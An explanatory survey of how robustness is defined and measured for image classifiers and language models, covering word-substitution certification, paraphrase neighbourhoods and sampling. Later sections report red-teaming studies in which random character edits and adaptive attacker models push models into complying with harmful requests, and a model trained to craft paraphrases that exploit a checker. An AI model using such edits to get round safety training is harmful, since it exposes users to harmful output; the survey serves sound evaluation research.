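# Probabilistic robustness of language models with discrete inputs and sampled outputs

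## What is probabilistic robustness, and why is it hard to define for language models?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly when its input changes slightly. Probabilistic robustness is one way to measure this. An evaluator chooses a method for making small random changes to the input and estimates how often the model then goes wrong. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, take in and produce text, and they usually give a different answer each time they receive the same prompt. These differences remove much of what makes the definition work for image classifiers.

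### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. This drawing is called sampling. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that came before:

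P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model maps a prompt to a probability distribution over answers, which is how Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) treat it in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They also point out that nobody can write that distribution out in full. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, so evaluators have to sample some answers and generalise from them.

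Temperature is the sampling setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 7 times as likely at T = 1, about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5, and less than 3 times as likely at T = 2. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

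Commercial services often give different outputs for the same prompt even under greedy decoding (temperature zero), which should always give the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, examines why and reports a test in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different completions. The programmer Willison (2025) highlighted the main cause, which is that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. Different batch sizes lead to slightly different rounding, sometimes enough to make a different token rank highest. For some models, users can't choose greedy decoding at all. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature the user sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

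Measuring a failure rate also requires deciding which answers are failures. With a classifier, the evaluator simply compares the returned label with the correct one. Free text needs a judge, which can be a rule, a person or another model, to label each output 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Comparing strings isn't enough, because different strings can have the same meaning. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which recommend the same treatment. Depending on the purpose of the test, a failure may be a wrong sum or help with something the model should have refused. The measured failure rate therefore depends on the judge, including any mistakes the judge makes.

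### Three definitions for an image classifier

Let h be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label. A perturbation δ is a list of small numbers, one to add to each pixel value, and ‖δ‖ is its size, for instance the largest change to any single pixel. Under the worst-case definition, the classifier is robust at x if

h(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call this local robustness and define it for a deterministic network, which always returns the same output for the same input. An adversarial example is a perturbed image within distance ε of x that gets a different label, and a single one means the network is not locally robust at x.

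The average-case definition needs a distribution r over perturbations, such as uniform noise on all δ of size at most ε. The quantity of interest is the expected failure under that noise:

Pr[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ], with δ drawn from r.

Evaluators then average it over many test images. The probabilistic definition starts from the same number but compares it with a tolerance ρ. The classifier is robust at x if

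Pr[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] ≤ ρ, with δ drawn from r,

so failures may occupy at most a share ρ of the neighbourhood, as measured by r. A model's score is the share of test images that pass.

Two classifiers with the same average failure rate can differ once a threshold is applied to each image. Suppose one classifier gets 1% of the noisy versions of each of 100 images wrong, while another gets every noisy version of one image wrong and makes no errors on the other 99. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. With a threshold of ρ = 0.05, every image passes for the first classifier and one image fails for the second. With ρ = 0.005, all 100 images fail for the first classifier and still only one fails for the second. Many authors use "probabilistic robustness" to mean simply the probability of a correct output, with no threshold.

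The probabilistic approach began as a response to a shortcoming of formal verification, which tries to prove that no adversarial example exists. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) gave the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, and knowing only that they exist doesn't tell the manufacturer how common they are. Webb and colleagues proposed estimating the probability of a violation under an "input model", such as uniform noise within distance ε. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes this measure as the probability that the noise produces an adversarial example, which is zero if none lies within its reach. *PROVEN* (2018) developed a similar idea in parallel, with certificates for Gaussian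 or independent bounded noise. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) introduced the tolerance ρ in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, arguing that a few rare perturbations account for much of the accuracy lost in worst-case training. For a simple problem with two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, they proved that the gap between the best error under this definition and the best ordinary error shrinks at a rate of 1/√d for any ρ above zero, but does not vanish at ρ = 0.

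Robey and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, show how far apart the definitions can be. The tests let each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its range, with the noise drawn uniformly. The figures are percentages of test images, and "under attack" means against an algorithm that searches for the most damaging perturbation.

| Training method | Correct, no noise | Correct, average over noise | Robust at ρ = 0.01 | Correct under attack |
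|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (trained on attacked images) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The network in the bottom row classifies nearly 94% of images correctly under random noise but fewer than 1% under attack. Since an attack can miss adversarial examples, true worst-case robustness may be even lower. The ranking of models also depends on the definition. Ordinary training scores 7 points higher than adversarial training on the noise average but 3 points lower at ρ = 0.01. The method in the bottom row may owe some of its lead to the choice of comparisons. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven image datasets and found that adversarial training usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness more than methods aimed at probabilistic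 robustness did, though it lowered ordinary accuracy.

Which column matters depends on where the perturbations come from. A camera's sensor noise isn't chosen to make the network fail, so a low failure probability may be all an engineer needs. Webb and colleagues warned that their measure may not suit settings with an effective adversary. The harmful inputs may lie in a region so small that random draws never land in it, but an adversary can target that region directly.

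### What text lacks

Almost all work on probabilistic robustness concerns images. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) tabulated fifteen papers since 2019, nearly all on image classification. The only one on generative AI tested an image generator by altering characters in its text prompts, and Zhao listed the extension to generative models as an open problem. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) has since given a formal treatment of random prompt changes that preserve meaning. It finds that these changes shift the average output of a model's internal modules in a systematic direction, and that correcting this shift recovers much of the lost performance. But its certificates still measure distance to a decision boundary, as a classifier's would, and it leaves long-form answers to future work.

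Distance between inputs is hard to define for text. Adding 0.01 to every number in an image gives another image, but no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An evaluator can count edited words instead, but that count doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" into "The patient is allergic to penicillin" adds one word and reverses the meaning, while "Penicillin gives this patient an allergic reaction" changes most of the words and keeps it. For images, a small limit ε on the size of the change also makes it safe to assume that the correct label stays the same. A small edit to text doesn't guarantee this, so researchers build neighbourhoods from changes such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases, and have to check separately that the right answer has stayed the same. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, name the absence of a standard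 definition as an obstacle to comparing studies. Their own working definition covers natural noise, paraphrase, missing information and deliberate manipulation, but includes nothing that corresponds to a radius.

The average-case and probabilistic definitions also need a distribution over the neighbourhood. Uniform noise is an obvious default for a ball of perturbations because the ball has a volume, but a list of texts has none. If each text gets equal weight, the result depends on how someone drew up the list. Suppose the list contains two paraphrases and the model fails on one of them, so the failure share is 50%. Adding nine misspelt copies of the other paraphrase, all of which the model handles well, lowers the share to 9% with no change in the model. The mix of perturbations can affect real tests too. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes to the surface form of a prompt reduced performance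 the most, while paraphrases written by a language model had comparatively little effect and occasionally improved the results of open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. A test with a larger share of paraphrases would make the same model look more robust.

Even for images, the default distribution is less well justified than it looks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, observe that the true distribution of perturbations is rarely known, and that the uniform and Gaussian noise used in the literature is only illustrative. They propose taking the lowest probability of a correct output over a set of plausible distributions. This is cautious, but choosing the set then becomes the difficult part. If the set includes every distribution, one of them puts all its weight on the worst perturbation, and the measure becomes worst-case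 robustness. The 1/√d result of Robey and colleagues also depends on volume, because it assumes uniform noise over a ball in a high-dimensional space, and it has no obvious counterpart for a list of rewordings.

Sampled outputs make robustness harder to define. In every formula above, h(x + δ) ≠ y is either true or false. Webb and colleagues require this explicitly: their test of whether the network has violated a property is a deterministic function of the input. But a language model at a temperature above zero has only a probability of failing on each prompt. Since exp(z/T) is positive for every token, every finite text has some chance of appearing, including any text the judge would label a failure. Unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, no prompt could meet a literal worst-case definition, which allows no chance of failure. The average-case and probabilistic definitions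 still work, but they now contain two kinds of chance, one in the choice of rewording and one in the answer, and evaluators can combine them in several ways that give different results. If a tester samples one answer to a prompt and one to a rewording, any difference may come from the sampling instead of the rewording. Rauba and colleagues therefore compare many answers to each version.

### Notation

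A request is what someone wants from the model, however it is worded, such as the maximum daily dose of a drug. A prompt x is one exact text that expresses a request. The neighbourhood N(x) is the set of texts that count as small changes of x. The rewording distribution q(x′ | x), which replaces the noise distribution r, gives the probability of drawing each text x′ in N(x).

The failure probability of a prompt is

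p(x) = Pr[ J(x, Y) = 1 ], with Y sampled from P(· | x),

where J is the judge. The prompt is fixed in this formula, and all the chance lies in the output. If a judge labels 3 of 1,000 sampled answers to x as failures, the estimate of p(x) is 0.003. Every other text in N(x) has a failure probability of its own, and each of these numbers belongs to one model at one temperature under one judge.

An attempt consists of sending one prompt, sampling one output and judging it. The budget k is the number of attempts a tester or attacker may make on one request, whether by sending the same prompt k times or by trying different members of N(x).

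## What counts as a small change to a text?

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, fit character edits, word substitutions and paraphrases into one scheme. An altered text x′ belongs to the neighbourhood of x if it passes every one of a set of yes-or-no tests:

N(x) = { x′ : C₁(x, x′) = … = Cₙ(x, x′) = 1 }.

Tests for whether a change is small can concern meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, or whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which tests matter depends on the purpose of the change. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, while people who share pirated documents may not mind visible alterations as long as the content stays intact.

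A change that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. It is more common for a change to alter the meaning but not the label. For example, a glowing film review is still positive after "thriller" is changed to "comedy".

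### Character edits

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The neighbourhood is every text within d edits:

N(x) = { x′ : edit(x, x′) ≤ d }.

In a 100-character text written with 96 symbols, each character has 95 possible replacements, so 100 × 95 = 9,500 texts are one substitution away. Two substitutions give about 44.7 million texts, because there are 4,950 pairs of positions and 95² = 9,025 ways to replace the characters in each pair. A single insertion gives another 9,596.

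A computer can calculate edit distance exactly, without judging language, but the distance is no better a guide to meaning than a count of edited words. Morris and colleagues alter the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in several ways. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" takes four edits and changes the line's meaning. Their garbled version, with "conpp$haaare" for "compare" and "5umm3r's" for "summer's", is nine edits away, but a reader can still decipher it. In a prescription, one inserted zero turns "5 mg" into "50 mg". An evaluator who wants to imitate harmless typing errors therefore needs further rules, such as leaving numbers alone. Spelling and grammar checkers can also reverse many character edits, which is one reason *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) studies word substitutions instead.

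### Word substitutions

Let S(x, i) be the set of words allowed at position i of the text, including the word already there. The neighbourhood contains every combination of allowed words:

N(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i }.

Its size is the product of the sizes of these sets. If 8 words have 5 synonyms each, there are 6 choices at each of the 8 positions and 6⁸ = 1,679,616 texts, including the original. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) applied this definition to film reviews from IMDB, a standard dataset of positive and negative reviews. The median review had 10³¹ versions and the largest had 10²⁷¹.

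Jia and colleagues chose substitutes using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. These vectors had already been adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each word could have up to eight substitutes within a fixed distance, and a language model was used to rule out swaps that made the sentence much less likely. They checked every swap against the original sentence. The attack they built on had checked each swap against the latest altered version, so the same word could change several times and move further from the original word.

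Small changes in meaning can add up to a large one. Jia and colleagues considered making a model treat neighbouring words as identical, but it would then have to treat neighbours of neighbours as identical too. Such chains connected 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Single swaps also go wrong, often because a word has several senses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, lists "commend" under the intended sense and "urge" under another. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 swaps by an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. About 20% were synonyms in the intended sense, and 75% were synonyms in a different sense. Word vectors did worse by this standard. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours,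 in the same kind of adjusted vectors that Jia and colleagues used, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the intended sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense. Most of the rest had no recorded relation to the original word in WordNet. WordNet is a strict standard, and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate the remaining candidates, so some may be acceptable. A limit of eight neighbours should also exclude many of the worst ones.

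### Proving that the label never changes

A review can have 10³¹ versions, too many to run a classifier on, and an attack can miss the ones that change the label. Jia and colleagues obtained proofs of robustness with interval bound propagation, a method from image classification. At each position, the method takes the vectors of all the allowed words and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. Then, layer by layer, it computes the lowest and highest value each unit could have given the ranges in the layer before. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case the final ranges allow, no combination of allowed swaps can change the classifier's prediction.

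The boxes make the method cautious. Suppose three interchangeable words have the vectors (1, 4), (2, 3) and (1.5, 5), and the next layer computes 2a − b from a vector (a, b). The three words give −2, 1 and −2. The box allows any a from 1 to 2 and any b from 3 to 5, so the computed range runs from −3 to 1. The −3 comes from the point (1, 5), which isn't the vector of any word. A network can therefore be robust to every real swap and still fail to get a certificate, and the overestimate can grow with each layer.

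Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training networks to keep the worst-case bound low. The table gives their results, as percentages of 1,000 IMDB reviews, for a small convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words.

| Training method | Correct under attack | Proved correct for every combination of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With four random rewordings of each example | 35.2 | 0.3 |
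| To keep the worst-case bound low | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The true share of reviews that survive every combination lies between the two columns, so the last row gives it to within a percentage point. The method lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Training on random rewordings helped much less, because a few samples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible rewordings.

*SAFER* (2020) obtains a guarantee without access to the network's internal structure. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which classifies many random synonym versions of a text and returns the most common label. A number q, calculated from the synonym sets, limits how much any label's share can change when someone swaps words in the input. Suppose q is 0.2 and 85% of the random versions get the correct label. After any allowed swaps, that label keeps at least 65% and no other label can exceed 35%,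 so the smoothed classifier still returns the correct label. If the correct label started with 65%, there would be no guarantee.

More recent work limits how steeply a network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M, in which the entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input number j, at every possible input. If a word swap changes the inputs by amounts δⱼ, output i changes by at most

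Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

When this is too small to let another label overtake the correct one, the label is guaranteed. Bouri and Saoud add the entries of M to the quantity that training minimises, which favours networks with gentle slopes. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also penalise curvature, using a bound T on the second derivatives. Their limit on the change is

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

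But M already bounds the slope everywhere, so the first sum is enough by itself and the extra term can only loosen the limit. Any benefit must come from the penalty's effect on training.

The accuracies that these two papers describe as certified are not comparable with the 74.2% of Jia and colleagues, because the papers' results tables give them as accuracies under one particular search attack. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% for IMDB, and Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% for Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics. The 90.7% also counts only questions that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's accuracy on unaltered questions was 63.3%, so it would classify about 57% of all questions correctly both before and under attack. The same table lists the 2025 method at 67.3%, a figure taken from the earlier paper, which describes its test items only as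 a random sample. If that figure covers all questions, the reported gain of 23.4 points is actually a loss of about 10 points.

These methods apply to classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Besides convolutional networks, the growth-bound papers cover LSTMs, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward, and S4, a newer sequential design. Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy under attack using word vectors from BERT, a language model from 2018, but their bounds are for the small networks on top of it. The growth-bound methods also handle only substitutions that keep the number of words the same. For a language model that writes answers, the equivalent guarantee would be an upper bound on the failure probability p(x′) for every x′ in N(x), and none of these methods provides one. Jia and colleagues left it open whether interval bounds could give useful results even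 for machine translation.

### What word swaps leave out

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that the definition used in this line of work was borrowed from images and doesn't suit language. One version applies the worst-case definition to every point within distance ε of the text's word vectors. Most of those points correspond to no word, so a network can fail the test on inputs that no text could produce. Checking only the points that belong to real words avoids this problem but still covers only substitutions. A model can handle every swap in "the movie was good" without ever being tested on "an enjoyable thriller". Words such as "good" and "bad" can also have nearby vectors, so a guarantee may require the same label for texts that should have different ones.

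La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's alternative, semantic robustness, starts from a linguistic rule that generates new sentences from a given one. The model passes if its average accuracy on the new sentences is no more than a tolerance τ below its usual accuracy. They tested negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm, using templates such as "This … movie is not … …" with slots for a genre, an intensifier and a negative adjective. They trained 20 networks of each of four designs to classify film reviews. All four designs scored about 90% on ordinary test reviews but only 40% to 48% on negation, where guessing between two labels would give about 50%. They also concluded that networks trained for robustness by interval bound propagation handled these phenomena no better than ordinary networks, and sometimes worse.

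The experiments are weaker than the argument. The networks had about 40,000 parameters each, and part of their failure may come from their small size and limited training, since BERT scored 79% on the negation templates with about the same accuracy as they had on ordinary reviews. The robust networks were trained with ε at 0.001 or 0.01, while the word vectors spanned about 3.17. Regions that small may not contain any synonyms, whereas the boxes Jia and colleagues used enclosed all the allowed words. The results are also mixed. Interval training at the smaller ε raised the convolutional networks' accuracy on the negation templates from 38% to 50%, a statistically significant gain, though only to the level of guessing.

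Semantic robustness also differs from stability under small changes. The negation rule turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", which changes the right label. A model passes by changing its answer correctly, so the test measures whether it understands negation. The score is also an average over a list of texts, so it depends on how many sentences each template produces.

The objection about points that match no word is weaker in practice than it seems. Jia and colleagues found a gap of only 0.8 points between proven accuracy and accuracy under attack once the network had trained for the boxes, although the boxes may have contributed to the loss of ordinary accuracy. The objection about coverage holds without any experiment, because a set of one-for-one word swaps cannot contain a sentence with a different number of words. Any neighbourhood that includes most ways of saying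 the same thing therefore has to include paraphrases.

### Paraphrases and similarity scores

Paraphrases follow no simple rule, so a test needs a source of candidates and a way to accept or reject them. If G(x) is the set of candidates that a person or model has written for x, the neighbourhood is

N(x) = { x′ ∈ G(x) : A(x, x′) = 1 },

where A is 1 if the candidate counts as a paraphrase. The number of possible paraphrases has no clear upper limit, but G(x) often holds only a few. A kind of rewording that the writer never produces is missing from the test, however carefully someone checks the candidates.

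The easiest form of A to compute is a similarity score with a threshold. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Chiang and Lee found that scores from a widely used encoder barely distinguished good swaps from bad ones. As they replaced up to ten words in a news text, the score fell at almost the same rate with antonyms as with synonyms. Even replacing ten words with random common words usually left the score above 0.80, and many attacks set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower.

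*Elephant in the Room* (2020) found more support for automatic similarity scores. They generally agreed with people about how well different attacks preserved meaning, although BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, did worse. Both findings can be true, because a score can rank attacks correctly on average even when the scores of good and bad swaps overlap too much to show whether a particular sentence belongs in the neighbourhood.

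Morris and colleagues chose the threshold using human ratings. Raters scored whether a set of changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers set 4 as the standard. Two leading synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70. The researchers raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to 0.90 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Ratings rose to about 4, and the share of texts on which the attack succeeded fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp business reviews. Most of this effect came from the word threshold. Without it, success on Yelp rose to 74.6%, compared with 22.9% without the sentence threshold and 5.8% without the grammar checker.

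The same classifier can look fragile or fairly robust depending on which changes to a text count as small. Comparisons between attacks can also be misleading when the attacks define small changes differently. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its constraints were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often.

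### Asking people about the altered texts

In the largest of these human studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 people more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. Participants gave 88.8% of the original reviews their official label, positive or negative. They gave 71.9% of the altered reviews the original's label, so the alterations account for a drop of about 17 points. This figure ranged from 87.5% for the attack that best preserved the label to 55.4% for the two worst, barely better than guessing.

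The changes affected the meaning of the texts more than the labels people chose. Participants rated how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning at an average of 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4. A review can lose much of its content and still sound positive, so checking only the label would overstate how much meaning was preserved. The number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether people chose the original label, although texts with more changes lost more of their meaning. The study covered only sentiment in texts of up to 50 words, and many word changes don't affect sentiment.

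In tasks that depend on exact facts, small edits can more easily change a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual check of texts from a fact-checking dataset that its attack had altered. Only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense, even though automatic scores had been favourable. The paper suggests that its language model picked substitutes that fitted the sentence, whether or not they meant the same thing as the original words. Nearly all of these texts were aimed at a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have required more drastic changes.

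Checks of this kind cover only the texts that attacks select. An attack tries many versions of a text and keeps one that changes the model's answer, and a version whose meaning has changed is especially likely to do that. A random draw from the same neighbourhood could therefore be valid much more often. Natural edits are valid more often even after selection. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) examined edits such as copy-editing in reading-comprehension passages, and asked people to check 210 cases in which a model's answer had changed from right to wrong. People could still find the correct answer in 86% of them.

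### Using a model as the filter

Recent tests often use language models to write paraphrases and to check them. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this to test guard models, which label a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. A guard model is robust on a set of paraphrases if it gives each one the same label as the original response. One small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and decided which to keep. On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, more than 90% of the pairs it accepted as highly similar were correct. That result doesn't show how well it recognises its own mistakes, and a model that misunderstands a sentence when rewriting it may misunderstand it again when checking. Pinneri and Louizos also used two sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases that people had written and verified.

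Whether two texts mean the same thing can be debatable even when they are short. Pinneri and Louizos treat "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as having the same meaning, and one guard model gave them safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. The second sentence adds a reason for refusing and implies that the request was unsafe. Both responses are harmless, so labeling them differently is still an error, but the pair is a better example of a change that preserves the correct label than of one that preserves meaning.

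Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to paraphrase factual questions so that other models answer them wrongly. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, checked each paraphrase, and those it rejected during training earned no reward. It accepted 65% of paraphrases from Qwen2.5-3B, 87% from the trained model and 99% from Qwen3-8B. A high acceptance rate wasn't always a good sign, since Qwen3-8B tended to produce near-copies and scored 0.48 for diversity, compared with 0.93 for the trained model. DeepSeek-V3 also accepted 96% of its own paraphrases, which may be partly because the same model wrote and checked them. Training a model to satisfy the checker while causing wrong answers can reward it for exploiting the checker's mistakes, although Yu and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that changes in meaning don't explain the wrong answers.

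A few invalid paraphrases can make a small failure rate look much larger. Suppose a filter accepts 1,000 rewordings, and 50 of them change the right answer. The model answers all 50 correctly under their new meaning and makes real mistakes on 10 of the other 950. Scoring every response against the original answer gives 60 failures, or 6%, when the true rate is about 1%. The problem is worse when a question counts as failed if the model gets any of its paraphrases wrong. If each of five accepted paraphrases independently has a 5% chance of being invalid, about 23% of questions have at least one invalid paraphrase.

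Rejecting too many paraphrases distorts the result in the opposite direction. Yu and colleagues' worst-of-five measure is the share of initially correct questions with at least one paraphrase that is both accepted and answered wrongly. A question whose five paraphrases are all rejected stays in the total and counts as a success. A stricter checker can therefore only lower a model's failure rate, even if the model's answers stay the same.

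## How likely is each rewording supposed to be?

A neighbourhood specifies which rewordings count, but not how likely each one is. Suppose a request has ten rewordings, and a model using greedy decoding always fails on one of them and never on the other nine. If all ten are equally likely, the failure share is 10%. If a paraphrasing model supplies the rewordings and writes the bad one once in a thousand times, the share is 0.1%. If an opponent who knows the model picks the wording, the share is 100%. Only the probabilities differ between these cases, but with a tolerance ρ of 1%, the model passes only when the paraphrasing model supplies the rewordings.

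The average failure probability under a rewording distribution q is

F(q) = Σ q(x′ | x) p(x′), summed over the texts x′ in N(x).

A simple inequality limits how much F can change when one distribution replaces another. The total variation distance TV(q₁, q₂) is half the sum of |q₁ − q₂| over all the texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no text in common. For any model and judge,

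|F(q₁) − F(q₂)| ≤ TV(q₁, q₂).

Switching from equal weights to the paraphrasing model's weights lowers F by 9.9 points and moves 9.9% of the probability, if that model writes the other nine rewordings equally often. Switching from equal weights to the opponent's choice raises F by 90 points and moves 90% of the probability. Both changes in F are as large as the inequality allows. When two distributions barely overlap, a result under one puts almost no limit on the result under the other.

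### Where the probabilities can come from

Equal weights are easy to state and reproduce, and they need no data about users. But an evaluator still has to decide whether to weight the edits equally or the texts they produce. Deleting one random letter from "hello" gives "helo" with probability 2/5, because removing either "l" produces it. Giving equal weight to the four distinct results makes it 1/4. Uniform draws from a large neighbourhood also tend to have the maximum number of edits, or close to it. Of the 44.7 million texts within two substitutions of a 100-character text, 99.98% have exactly two. If eight words have six choices each, including the original, a uniform draw changes 6.7 of the eight on average, which is more than people usually change when they reword a question.

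A paraphrasing model writes more natural text, but the probabilities it gives to rewordings reflect its own tendencies and change with its instructions, temperature and version. It may almost never produce a wording that thousands of users would type.

For a service already in use, logged prompts are the most direct evidence of what people write. Companies often can't share these logs for privacy reasons, and the logs describe past users of an earlier version of the product. A log also seldom contains many wordings of the same request, so an evaluator must first group prompts by meaning, which again raises the problem of deciding when two texts mean the same thing. None of the four studies below takes its weights from logs.

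If the concern is deliberate misuse, the output of an automated attacker is more relevant than any of these. The result applies to that attacker at that budget, and a better attacker may succeed more often. Many attackers also use each reply to generate the next prompt, so the distribution of prompts depends on the model under test, and two models are tested on different prompts.

### Random edits and automated attackers

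Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, measured how uniform random edits affect safety training. They randomly changed each of 450 harmful requests, drawn from 45 categories, 25 times, independently of how the model replied. Some changes inserted a random string at the start, at the end or inside the request. Others replaced, inserted or deleted single characters at scattered positions. The number of characters affected was 5% of the request's length. The tests covered 17 models. Most tests used greedy decoding, so only the edits could make the answers differ in those tests.

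The success rate depended on the kind of edit. Llama 3 8B complied with 23.6% of the unchanged requests. Attempts with random strings added at the end succeeded on 26.0% of requests, and attempts with random deletions succeeded on 40.0%. For nearly all models, scattered edits raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on average, often about twice as much as inserted strings. Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered edits disrupt how the software splits the request into tokens. A test that makes "random edits to 5% of the text" therefore also needs to specify the mix of edits.

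These success rates also depend on a scoring rule. The judge, itself a language model, made mistakes, so the researchers labelled 1,220 sets of answers by hand and set a separate threshold for each kind of edit. A request counted as a success if the judge labelled at least one of 25 answers a failure for strings added at the end, two for deletions and three for replaced characters. These thresholds affect one of the paper's conclusions, that random edits tend to reduce success when the answers are also sampled. For Llama 3 8B at temperature 0.7, sampling answers to the unchanged requests gave a success rate of 38.7% with a threshold of one. Replacing characters gave the same rate with a threshold of three, but 55.4% with a threshold of one. Adding strings at the end did lower the rate, to 30.0%, with a threshold of one.

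Vega and colleagues also ran two existing attacks at a similar budget. One fills in a fixed fictional template with randomly drawn settings, so it also samples from a fixed distribution. The other uses a model to revise its prompts based on the target's replies. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one labelled failure when the target uses greedy decoding. The budget is 1 for the unchanged request, 25 for both random edits and the template, and 27 for the adaptive attack.

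| Model | Unchanged | Most successful kind of random edit | Fictional template | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1 | 40.4 | 81.3 | 98.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | 48.7 | 47.8 | 98.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 97.1 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7 | 55.8 | 95.4 | 100.0 |

The failure rates of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differ by a point on unchanged requests, by almost 60 points under the template, and by very little under the adaptive attacker. Vega and colleagues found that both attacks tend to make a request milder, so the judge counts an answer as a failure even though it contains little harmful content. This accounts for part of the rise towards 100%. Some of the milder prompts arguably don't belong to the neighbourhood of the original request.

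Training against one distribution doesn't always protect against a similar one. A version of the model Zephyr 7B had learned to resist attack strings about 20 tokens long. It was also safer against long random strings, but this protection faded as the strings got shorter. It also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that ended in a random string.

### Worst paraphrases and quantiles

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights for rewordings by reporting the worst result on a list of them. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark for this, now usually called RobustAlpaca. It contains 100 everyday queries, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and people checked and revised. A model's score is its win rate, the estimated probability that GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers the model's answer to its own. Llama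 2 70B had a win rate of 32.2% on the original wordings and 29.2% on average over all eleven. Its win rate was 9.4% with the worst wording of each query and 54.9% with the best. For the other six models, the gap between worst and best was 32 to 54 points.

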